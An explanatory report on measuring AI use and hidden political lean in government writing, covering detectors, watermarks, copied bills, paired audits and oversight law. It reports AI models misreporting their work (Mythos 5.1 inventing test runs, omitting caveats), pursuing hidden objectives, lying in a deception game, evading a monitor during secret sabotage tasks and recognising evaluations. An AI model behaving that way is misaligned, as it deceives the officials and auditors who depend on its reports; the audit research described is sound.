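The Swedish texts are motions, which are proposals from members. The British texts are written statements, which nearly always come from ministers, and civil servants usually draft them. Suvanto's team calls all of these texts motions, as does Chalmers University of Technology in its press release, *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, but the British figures are evidence about government departments more than about ordinary MPs. Comparing them with the Swedish figures is therefore weak evidence of which country's members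 use more AI.

### Correcting for false positives

Almost no one could have used a chatbot to write a ministerial statement in 2021, so the 2.4% flagged that year must be almost entirely false positives. The press release mentions only one error on the 2021 texts, which is correct for whole texts, but when it checked paragraph by paragraph, the program wrongly flagged about 18 of roughly 770 British statements.

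Checking each paragraph separately gives the program more chances to be wrong. If a paragraph written by a human has a 0.2% chance of being wrongly flagged, a statement with 12 such paragraphs has a 2.4% chance of at least one wrong flag, and one with 40 has a 7.7% chance.

The 2021 figure can be used to correct the later ones. If *f* is the false positive rate and *h* is the share of AI-assisted texts that the detector catches, then

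true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

The table applies this to the British statements, assuming that the detector catches every AI-assisted text (*h* = 1).

| Year | Flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 8.1% | 5.9% |
| 2026, to April | 15.5% | 13.4% |

The correction matters most when AI use is rare. It cuts the 2026 figure by about an eighth but the 2023 figure by more than half, so a journalist who accused a minister based on a 2023 flag would have been wrong more than half the time.

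The estimate for 2022 must still be too high, because ChatGPT came out only on 30 November that year. The false positive rate may have risen as ministers wrote about new subjects, or the difference from 2021 may be chance, since it amounts to only about nine statements. Using the 2022 rate for *f* instead would put the 2026 estimate at 12.4%. If the detector caught only 80% of AI-assisted statements, however, the 2026 estimate would rise to nearly 17%. The estimates increase sharply over time under any of these assumptions. The team also found that requiring a score of about 8 would have brought British false positives close to zero while still classifying about 90% of the 2021 statements, making most of this correction unnecessary.

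This method assumes that people in 2026 write as they did in 2021. If civil servants have picked up phrases from chatbots, some of the increase could come from people who wrote every word themselves.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also counts flags on old texts as errors, and reports a test of that assumption. A simple detector had flagged 1,593 of 20,100 web pages from before chatbots. Pangram 4, a newer version of the commercial detector behind *The Economist*'s figures on parliamentary speeches, flagged only two of the same pages, and neither was among the 1,593. The simple detector's flags were evidently mistakes rather than detections of early machine writing.

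### More accurate detectors

Pangram is a neural network trained on many human and AI texts. Nobody can explain its results by reading a list of weights, but it makes far fewer errors on single paragraphs than the parliamentary detector does. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages all dated from before ChatGPT. In the hardest test, the AI was given five passages by one author and imitated their style.

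| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, simple request | AI passages missed, imitating an author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 (18%) |

Even an aide who isn't trying to cheat would naturally give the AI some of the minister's old speeches to make a new one sound like the minister. Counts of AI use in parliaments may therefore miss the more careful users, though Epoch AI tested the detectors on blogs, fiction and scientific writing, not speeches. All three detectors did worst on scientific writing, missing about a quarter of the imitations or slightly more.

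Ordinary chatbots can now also identify AI-written text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave general-purpose models a text and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts, while Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which had little reason to welcome the result. Checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with one of OpenAI's models and $376 with Pangram. An AI with a hidden aim might lie about its own writing, so a parliament would do better to ask a model from a different company.

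Claude Opus 5.5 also correctly identified the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no model exceeded 35% for the eight other developers. The test used stories, news articles and opinion pieces. If the method also works on speeches, researchers could estimate how many members of a chamber rely on the same company's AI, and therefore how many a hidden aim in that AI could influence.

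The models could sometimes name a human author. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews of scientific papers. This ability might expose a well-known lobbyist who had ghostwritten a minister's article. But the models rarely recognised people whose writing they did not already know, and that presumably includes most parliamentary researchers. The same ability threatens officials who anonymously leak evidence of wrongdoing.

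Other researchers have much less confidence in detectors. A study that the University of Florida (2026) publicised in May found that a simple change to the AI made them almost useless, and its co-author Patrick Traynor said that current tools are not reliable enough to measure how common AI writing is. These results conflict less than they seem to, because detectors work well on people who don't try to hide their use of AI, as most politicians don't, but badly on people who do, which would include anyone trying to steer a vote covertly.

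Results also depend heavily on the detector. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes how the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, tried several tools on ten of its own articles from before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none, but another tool rated all ten as mostly AI-written. Even good detectors are less reliable on short texts. Chicago Booth reports that three commercial ones lost accuracy on passages of fewer than 50 words. If an AI changed "intends to" to "will" in a minister's speech, the edit would be far too short for any of them to detect.

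### Watermarks

A company can make its AI's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a pattern that readers don't notice. In one common design, a secret key marks half of the possible next words as favoured each time the AI chooses a word, and the AI picks from that half slightly more often. Someone with the key can then count the favoured words. A person who had never seen the key would use about 100 of them in a 200-word text, and the chance of using 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000.

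This false positive rate can be calculated directly, without a collection of old speeches to estimate it from. But a watermark works only if the AI's maker adds it. Australia's ADM+S Centre points out that Google's SynthID cannot identify text from ChatGPT, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Rewriting the text with another AI can also weaken or remove it. Watermarks offer least protection against a disloyal insider at the AI company, who might be able to switch them off for chosen users.

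### Three years of campaign material

Large-scale detection can still go wrong if nobody checks the error rates. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, November 2026) covers 12,977 candidates for American offices from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples from campaign websites, emails and posts on X, and an OpenAI model flagged 6.1% of about 105,000 images. The researchers found one website that disclosed its use of AI, and no disclosures in a sample of 505 posts with flagged images.

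The campaign study counted texts that Pangram had labelled "Mixed" as AI-generated. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that counting mixed labels makes Pangram's false positive rate much higher. The campaign study's material starts in 2023, so it has no pre-chatbot texts to estimate a correction from. Running the same test on archived campaign websites from 2020 would provide that correction.

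The image figure has a worse problem, because the detector seems to flag too many ordinary pictures. The researchers checked it on 340 pictures that an earlier study had labelled, half as AI-generated and half as not. Their percentages imply that it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 ordinary pictures, or roughly 10%. At that rate, it would flag 10% of a collection containing no AI images, more than the 6.1% it flagged in the campaigns. The earlier study's labels may contain mistakes, or the detector may do better on campaign photographs, but the 6.1% still can't support any estimate of how many images AI made.

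AI content increased significantly between 2024 and 2025 in campaigns for state legislatures and the US House of Representatives. This increase is more convincing than the levels themselves, because a constant error rate would not make the figures rise. Incumbents used about 20% less AI content than challengers.

Spending records showed that 129 candidates had reported paying for AI tools, but about half of them had no flagged content. The detectors did not necessarily miss anything, because many candidates had bought tools for jobs such as managing phone calls.

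### Copied laws

People were looking for hidden authors in legislation before chatbots existed. American interest groups write "model bills" and encourage state legislators to introduce them as their own. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016) describes a program that finds text copied from model bills, using a method that biologists developed to compare genes.

The program looks for the best-matching stretch of two documents. It adds two points for each word that matches and subtracts one for each word that differs or is missing, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, a guide from the fellowship programme that built it. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, give an example from two real bills, which include these passages:

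- Alaska: "adding new sections to read: article 6. compact for a balanced budget"
- North Carolina: "adding a new article to read: article 80. compact for a balanced budget"

The ten matching words add 20 points. The extra "a", the change from "sections" to "article" and the change from 6 to 80 each subtract a point, leaving 17. The program's makers got good results by keeping only scores above 100, which require more than 50 matching words. A lower cutoff would find more copies but also more coincidental matches, because bills share many standard legal phrases, such as "is amended by adding".

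The method compares passages rather than whole documents, so it can find one page by a lobbyist in a 900-page bill. Comparing every pair of documents could have taken thousands of years, so its developers used a search engine to pick the 100 most similar documents for each bill and compared the bill only with those. Among 500,000 state bills and 2,400 model bills, they found 45,405 matches between state bills and 14,137 between model bills and state bills.

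One match involved a 2015 Wisconsin law banning most abortions after about 20 weeks, which was almost word for word the same as a famous Texas bill and 72 others. About a thousand news articles covered the Wisconsin bill, but few mentioned the shared wording, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Data match*.

"Copy, Paste, Legislate", a 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, compared model bills with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress. It found that over eight years legislators had introduced at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills. More than 2,100 of them became law.

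Reporters then asked more than 50 of the sponsors where their bills had come from. Half knew that they had sponsored a model bill. Twenty did not know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill, and five insisted that they had written all of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, was stunned to learn that he had put his name to 72 copied bills, most of them after reading a short memo that did not name the author. A lobby had got its wording into law without using AI, through legislators who did not know where the wording came from.

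### Following an idea after the words have changed

Word matching finds nothing if the source is private or somebody has rewritten the text. Data Science for Social Good's *Tracing Policy Ideas From Lobbyists Through State Legislatures* treated the effort of rewriting as a safeguard, because a lobbyist would have to rewrite a bill 50 times to get it through 50 states without detection. That was a reasonable deterrent in 2015, but an AI can now produce 50 versions within minutes, and each can have the same legal effect.

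Researchers have therefore tried to compare meanings. For *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) collected about 49,000 position papers from lobby groups and 51,000 speeches by members. They used language models to summarise these texts, then measured how similar the summaries were and whether statements in one followed from statements in another.

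The researchers had no list of genuine links to check the results against, so they used records of which members and lobbies had shared each other's posts on Twitter or held meetings. Given one pair with a known link and one without, their best method would rank the linked pair higher 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough to suggest where a journalist should look, but not to accuse anybody. The researchers stress that a match shows similar views and does not prove that the lobby influenced the member.

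A newer method looks for ideas that came from an AI, even if a person wrote the final text. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) reduce each document to an outline of what the writer decided to say, such as a claim, an example or an objection, and reword the outline to remove traces of style. They trained their detector on a million of these outlines, made from web pages that Pangram had labelled as human- or AI-written.

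To test IdeaLens, they had 17 computer scientists write 50 stories from outlines of AI-written ones. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these stories, and Pangram flagged 8%. IdeaLens also worked in the other direction, flagging only 7% of the texts an AI wrote from a detailed human plan, while Pangram flagged 92%. A month later, Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could recognise the AI's ideas in 98% of texts that people wrote from them.

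This is more relevant to steering, because an AI that a politician consults before writing can influence what the speech is about. But stories are very different from speeches on energy policy. IdeaLens also tends to classify claims as AI-generated if they contain numbers without enough context to check them. Politicians made such claims long before chatbots existed, so it may misclassify claims they came up with themselves.

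One newspaper article shows the limits of such a flag. In August 2026, Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and he replied that of course he had used AI. The *Journal*'s opinion editor, Paul Gigot, said nobody could doubt that the views were Druckenmiller's own. IdeaLens gave a 98.3% probability that the ideas had come from an AI. Rajendhran and colleagues note that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Even if the AI suggested the arguments, Druckenmiller may already have agreed with all of them.

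### From shared words to a hidden aim

Suppose the minister's statement on the power station shares 60 words with a gas company's position paper. The company may have supplied those words to the minister, it may have copied them from an earlier speech by the minister, or both may have copied a report by the energy regulator. Publication dates can rule out some of these explanations, and drafts or emails may show which of the others is correct.

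Even if the company supplied the words, it may not have changed the decision. Nearly all the American sponsors defended copying model bills or had no opinion on it, so many would probably have backed a similar law in different words. Murt said he would reconsider his support for two of his 72 bills once he knew more about them. This is weak evidence, since he said it to a reporter after the fact, but it suggests that the lobbies' wording led him to support only a few bills he didn't want.

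Finding an AI's words in a text reveals even less about an aim than finding a lobby's. A lobby's interests are usually obvious from its name or its funders, but the same model may write for the minister, the opposition and the gas company. A flagged sentence in favour of the power station would look the same whether the minister asked for it or the AI preferred it. If the AI left the cheaper alternative out of a briefing, there would be no sentence to trace.

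## Measuring a hidden lean in a model's output

An AI may leave an option out of a minister's briefing without a trace, but include it when asked to brief the minister's opponents. Comparing the two briefings can reveal the omission. Auditors call this paired testing.

### The same request for both sides

An auditor could ask an AI for the best case for licensing the power station and then, in a new conversation, for the best case against. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would suggest a lean. One pair proves little, though, because chatbots answer the same question differently each time and one side may have better arguments.

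Swapping names gives a clearer standard of fairness than swapping opinions. An honest adviser might well prefer wind to gas, but it has no reason to write a better speech for Ahmed than for Brown if both ask for the same one. Swapping names is also the natural test for a secret loyalty.

### The companies' own tests

The tests that AI companies have published mostly swap the political opinion in a request and compare the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mainly from American politics. The requests included persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on even-handedness, which meant that both answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%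 and Llama 4 66%.

Anthropic used its own model, Sonnet 4.5, to grade its models and their rivals. It repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed only 85% of the time. The two models differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether dodging a request counts as bias.

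Anthropic also tested the models under unequal conditions. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model before every conversation, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It acknowledges that these instructions can change the scores noticeably.

For detecting covert steering, a bigger problem is that the scores don't show which side a model favours. A score of 95% means that roughly 68 of the 1,350 pairs were unequal. The score would be the same whether those pairs were split evenly between left and right, which would mean no lean, or all favoured one side, which would mean a clear lean.

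Newer models score higher on the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came mostly from better scores on requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user. Anthropic has published the test, so outsiders can repeat it, but a dishonest developer could also train a model to pass it.

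OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
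- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 for bias, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged questions produced the most bias, and liberal ones had a stronger effect than conservative ones.

Edwards (2025) objected in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the company never defines "bias" and is mainly trying to stop certain behaviours, such as echoing a user's emotional language. A model could avoid those behaviours and still recommend the same party's energy policy whenever somebody asked an open question, though the test's category for one-sided coverage might catch some cases. OpenAI also excluded web searches, so a similar test would probably have missed Grok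 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), last updated in October, says the company still monitors political bias but gives no new scores.

An outside test had much worse results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure does not show how many answers were biased.

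Another option is to ask users. The political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the instructions made many of the models seem more neutral, and users trusted them more. Asking users is a sensible way to measure a slant they can see, but a covert adviser would try to appear neutral to them. In the city budget experiment, nearly half of the people with a biased AI did not notice the bias.

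### How many decisions it takes

Suppose that officials often ask an AI to choose between two sides, in cases where a fair adviser would favour each side half the time. The number of decisions needed to detect a lean is about

n = (1.4 / d)²

where d is the lean as a fraction, for example 0.05 if the AI favours one side 55% of the time. The 1.4 comes from two customary choices. A fair AI should fail the test only 5% of the time, and the test should catch a leaning AI 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power. Together these require the lean to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the typical chance error. For n decisions near 50%, that error is 0.5 / √n, and 2.8 × 0.5 is 1.4.

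The table applies the formula to an office that makes 20 such decisions a week and to 100 offices that pool their records.

| Lean | Decisions needed | One office | 100 offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 784 | 9 months | 3 days |
| 2 points | 4,900 | Nearly 5 years | 2½ weeks |
| 0.05 points | 7.8 million | 7,500 years | 75 years |

A single office would take most of a year to notice a fairly strong lean and might never notice a weak one. Pooled records would reveal either within weeks. By the same formula, 1,350 pairs like Anthropic's could reveal a lean of about 4 points if the graders recorded which side got the better answer.

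The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but asking one question in 784 wordings mostly shows how the AI handles that question. The formula also assumes that 50% is the fair result. If gas companies submit better applications, an honest AI will favour them more often, and auditors will need to compare its choices with another benchmark, such as the choices of experienced officials.

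### One decision in a thousand

The last row of the table describes an AI that is fair in 999 decisions out of 1,000 and always favours a certain gas company in the other one. In that decision, its chance of favouring the company is 100%, compared with 50% for a fair AI, but its average over all 1,000 decisions is only 50.05%. The biased decision might be about the power station, and the fair ones about bus timetables and office furniture.

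Auditors can make up millions of requests and run them automatically instead of waiting 75 years for real decisions. These tests can reveal the lean only if the requests include whatever triggers it.

If the auditor already suspects the power station decision, ten trials can reveal a bias that would barely show in an average over millions of decisions. She can give the AI the two bids ten times, swapping the companies' names in half of the trials. An honest adviser should pick the better bid whichever company's name is on it, and so name each company about five times. Even an AI that chose at random would name the same company all ten times in only about one test in 500.

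This works only if the AI treats the trial like the real decision. People must also know in advance which decisions matter, but they usually do. They can tell without statistics that a power station licence deserves more attention than a furniture order. Rare, important decisions need direct scrutiny even when the AI's average results look good.

### Judging one answer at a time

An auditor could have another AI check each answer for signs of manipulation instead of comparing answers. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well this works. They defined ten kinds of "hidden intention", including political manipulation, covert advertising and false claims of consensus. They then set up two small models to produce answers with and without these intentions, using 4,000 prompts, half of which were meant to trigger one.

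GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones when it was told exactly what kind of manipulation to look for. When it was told only to look for manipulation in general, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. With the same general instructions, o3 missed 52% but wrongly flagged only 3%, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% but wrongly flagged 66%. GPT-5.4, a newer model, still missed 27% and wrongly flagged 10%.

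Those error rates look tolerable when half of the answers are manipulative, but manipulation in ordinary use is probably much rarer. If a share π of answers is manipulative, the share of flags that are correct is

(hit rate × π) / (hit rate × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

| Share of answers that are manipulative | Correct flags, GPT-4.1 told what to look for | Correct flags, o3 with general instructions |
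|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 94% |
| 10% | 49% | 64% |
| 1% | 8% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

In the last row, GPT-4.1 would catch 88 of the 100 manipulative answers in a batch of 100,000, but an investigator would have to pick them out from almost 10,000 false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to below 0.1%.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that current methods can't enforce bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act. They also argue that real cases would be harder to detect than those in their study, because the study's manipulation was obvious and each conversation had only one exchange.

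Their definition of a hidden intention is very broad, however. When they looked for examples in public chatbots, they counted excessive caution and Grok 3 mocking a user for ordering a family-size pizza. Such behaviour is poor evidence of an aim, though it may be unpleasant.

Unreliable flags can still be useful across many answers. If auditors know that GPT-4.1 flags exactly 10% of clean answers, manipulation in one answer in 1,000 would raise the rate to 10.08%. They could detect that rise with about 1.2 million answers, though they would not know which answers were manipulative. Omissions will also be hard to detect if the judge reviews one answer at a time.

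### Looking inside the model

Auditors with enough access can examine the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to get high marks from the program that scored its answers in training, even when users would not want the result. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the aim. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data found the aim. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

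Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and these teams had reason to expect that something was wrong. But a ministry using an AI over the internet has the same kind of access as the fourth team.

Access may not be enough if the tools are poor. Some tools break a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, called features, and use another AI to label each one with a topic such as "bananas" or "deception". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether the deception features became active when models lied. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the fascists, gave the model that role, and had the other players demand to know which side it was on. All 38 models they tried lied at least once.

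Most of the deception features the researchers examined stayed inactive during the lies. Turning more than 100 of these features up or down in one Llama model did not stop it from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning them. In a second experiment, about insider trading, the researchers ignored the features' labels and compared overall patterns of activity. These patterns separated cases where the model made the trade from cases where it refused. But the features that best separated them concerned subjects such as trade execution and securities regulation, so they may have reflected the topic of the answer rather than the model's dishonesty.

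The team calls its findings preliminary. It ran two to 30 games per model, and a bluff in a game built around bluffing is weak evidence about a model's aims elsewhere. The experiment is better evidence that auditors should not trust the labels without checking them.

A newer tool translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic used it on Mythos 5.1 conversations, mostly from an early version, that its monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one, the model said that a new strategy for a computer game had won decisively in its test runs. The translation indicated that the model had never run any tests and was making them up.

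The tool also found cases in which the model seemed to treat a caveat as important but left it out of the answer. A covert adviser would do something very similar. Anthropic did not consider these cases signs of serious misalignment, and a model can omit a caveat to keep an answer short. But if its translations are reliable, the tool could help auditors find omissions that readers of the finished briefing would not notice.

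### Tests of manipulation

Companies also test whether their models can manipulate people. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often an AI used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. Using the tactics more often did not make the AI more persuasive on public policy, so an auditor who counted only the tactics would have been misled.

Anthropic tests whether a model can run a whole influence campaign. It puts the model on simulated social media platforms, with account bans and other obstacles, and tells it to discourage people from voting for a candidate or to inflame divisions in a country. A version of Mythos 5.1 with less safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two tasks, while the equivalent version of Mythos 5 scored 24 and 23.5. The fully trained Mythos 5.1 refused both tasks.

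Those scores fall in the range for Anthropic's higher risk level, which covers models that can run deceptive campaigns with less than 10% human oversight. The company still called the result inconclusive. The model had nearly reached the maximum score, and its targets were other copies of Claude, which may be easier or harder to fool than people. The test measures what a model can do when told to, so it can't show whether the model has an aim of its own.

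Other tests measure whether a model can do something harmful without a monitor noticing. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an ordinary computing task and secret instructions to also complete a harmful one, while another Claude model monitored it. In one set of tasks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded unnoticed in about 16% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning and about 25% when it couldn't. Each of these tasks contained a definite harmful action for the monitor to find, an advantage that a minister's staff would lack.

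### Measurements from real use

Tests before release cannot show how often a problem occurs in use. OpenAI therefore ran its bias grader on a sample of real ChatGPT responses and estimated that less than 0.01% showed any sign of political bias. This estimate is reassuring about obvious bias, but it is low partly because few people ask about politics. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. A rate of 0.01% would also mean 100,000 biased responses in every billion.

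In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied a broader problem than hidden lean. They searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for these effects, so a company that relied on complaints would probably miss many of them.

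Neither study was designed to find a hidden aim. A model that slanted only its advice on energy licences might produce a few dozen slanted answers in a sample of millions, and each might look reasonable.

The version people use can also differ from the one auditors tested. Customers who build their own services on Claude can give it political instructions that Anthropic's consumer product would not have. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to make claims it recognised as false when its instructions asked for them and it judged the harm to be low. A ministry's customised assistant could therefore have a lean that the original model did not, so auditors would need to test the assistant itself and retest it after every change to its instructions.

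### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, which is becoming harder to take for granted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. In one test, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra a forbidden shortcut on difficult hacking problems. The model never took it, whereas an earlier model had taken it most of the time. But GPT-6 Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the trials, and a critic argued that it had probably recognised the setup as a test. The card cautions that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

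A model can process a conversation as a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it, and it behaved well. Nobody mentioned grading, but the translation of its internal activity repeatedly described the conversation as a scored exercise. Good behaviour in a suspected test is weaker evidence that a model would behave well with a real minister.

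A model could also pass a test by misbehaving too rarely for the auditors to see it. If it acted on a hidden aim in one answer out of 10,000, a test of 4,000 answers would have a 67% chance of finding nothing. To check whether its models could do this, Anthropic asked them to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Without outside help in choosing when to act, no model took the action in 4,000 attempts. But a model loyal to one gas company would not need to act at random, because the company's licence application would rarely come up anyway.

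Paired tests can reduce the problem if auditors build them from real requests and change only the names. A model that can't distinguish the copy from the original has no basis for treating them differently. Even then, a request about a famous minister may be hard to disguise, because the model's training data will show the minister's real party.

### How people caught Grok

In 2025, outsiders noticed several political leans in xAI's Grok without using any of these statistics. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about other subjects, such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. In July,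 after another change, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Later that month, users saw Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions.

People caught these leans quickly for several reasons. Grok posts many of its replies publicly on X, where thousands of people can compare them. In May, its remarks were unrelated to the questions, so a single reply could raise suspicion. Grok 4 displayed its searches, which included Musk's name. Users also knew who owned the company and what he thought, so they knew which lean to look for.

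An AI that briefs ministers in private gives outsiders far fewer chances to notice a lean. Its answers stay on the subject, the office may never see its searches, and nobody can compare its briefings with those in another department unless someone keeps both. Publishing its instructions would expose a lean written into them, as in February, but not one that came from the model's training.

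## Rules and routines that leave a record

A department that keeps its AI briefings can compare them later, but someone needs a reason to do so. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for the US Congress to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects the agencies' work on its own initiative, usually by sampling it. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain, and investigates when they do.

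McCubbins and Schwartz argued that alarms are more efficient for Congress than routine monitoring, because the people who complain do most of the work of finding out what went wrong. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) notes that alarms also make headlines, while routine monitoring earns politicians few votes.

### When nobody raises the alarm

Complaints work poorly against covert steering because the people it affects don't know about it. For example, a minister who doesn't know that a briefing left out the cheapest way to replace a power station won't complain about the omission.

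Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review other weaknesses. People complain when a decision hurts them but not when they gain unfairly, just as students report grades that are too low but not grades that are too high. A gas company that won a licence because of a slanted briefing will keep quiet. A losing bidder may complain, but losing bidders often do, and officials who hear too many weak complaints stop listening. Cameron and Gordon also argue that an election challenger's accusations help voters only if voters can check the evidence with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused politician can call the accusations fake.

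Records make complaints easier to check, since a bidder who obtains a briefing and its sources can point to an option the briefing left out. They also let inspectors check briefings that nobody has complained about. Suppose an AI slants 20 of a department's briefings in a year, and inspectors pick 5% of all briefings at random. They have a 64% chance of picking at least one slanted briefing, though they might not recognise it. It would be better to inspect every briefing behind a major decision and sample the rest.

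### Guidance and a British register

Much of the official guidance on political uses of AI is voluntary. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidelines, for example, published in December 2024, advise parliaments to keep people in charge of AI systems and to be open about how they use them. Recommendations to disclose AI use have had little visible effect in Britain and Sweden, where researchers found no disclosures in parliamentary texts.

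The British government's *AI Playbook*, from February 2025, tells civil servants to keep meaningful human control over AI. Departments must also use a public register, under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect the public. The requirement has been government policy since 2024, but it isn't a law. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 entries in the register in January 2025.

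An entry in the register describes a tool, not each use of it. A journalist can learn from an entry that a department sorts consultation responses with AI, but not how the AI sorted the responses about one power station. A minister's use of a chatbot for speech ideas would probably not appear in the register.

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and since 2 February 2025 its Article 5 has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies when a system has the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely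 to. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that all these conditions must be met.

This would be hard to prove in the power station case. An AI that invented a savings figure might have used a deceptive technique, but one that gave the minister a slanted selection of true arguments might not have. Investigators would also have to show that the minister would otherwise have decided differently. *Recital 29*, an official explanation of the ban from the European Commission, names harms to health and financial interests. Higher household bills might qualify. Damage to a fair political process is less clearly covered, though the wording does not exclude it.

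The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. The bans it added, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concern child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent, not politics.

### Labels and their exceptions

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Companies must also put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, except where the AI only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's material. For systems already on the market, they had until 2 December to add the marks.

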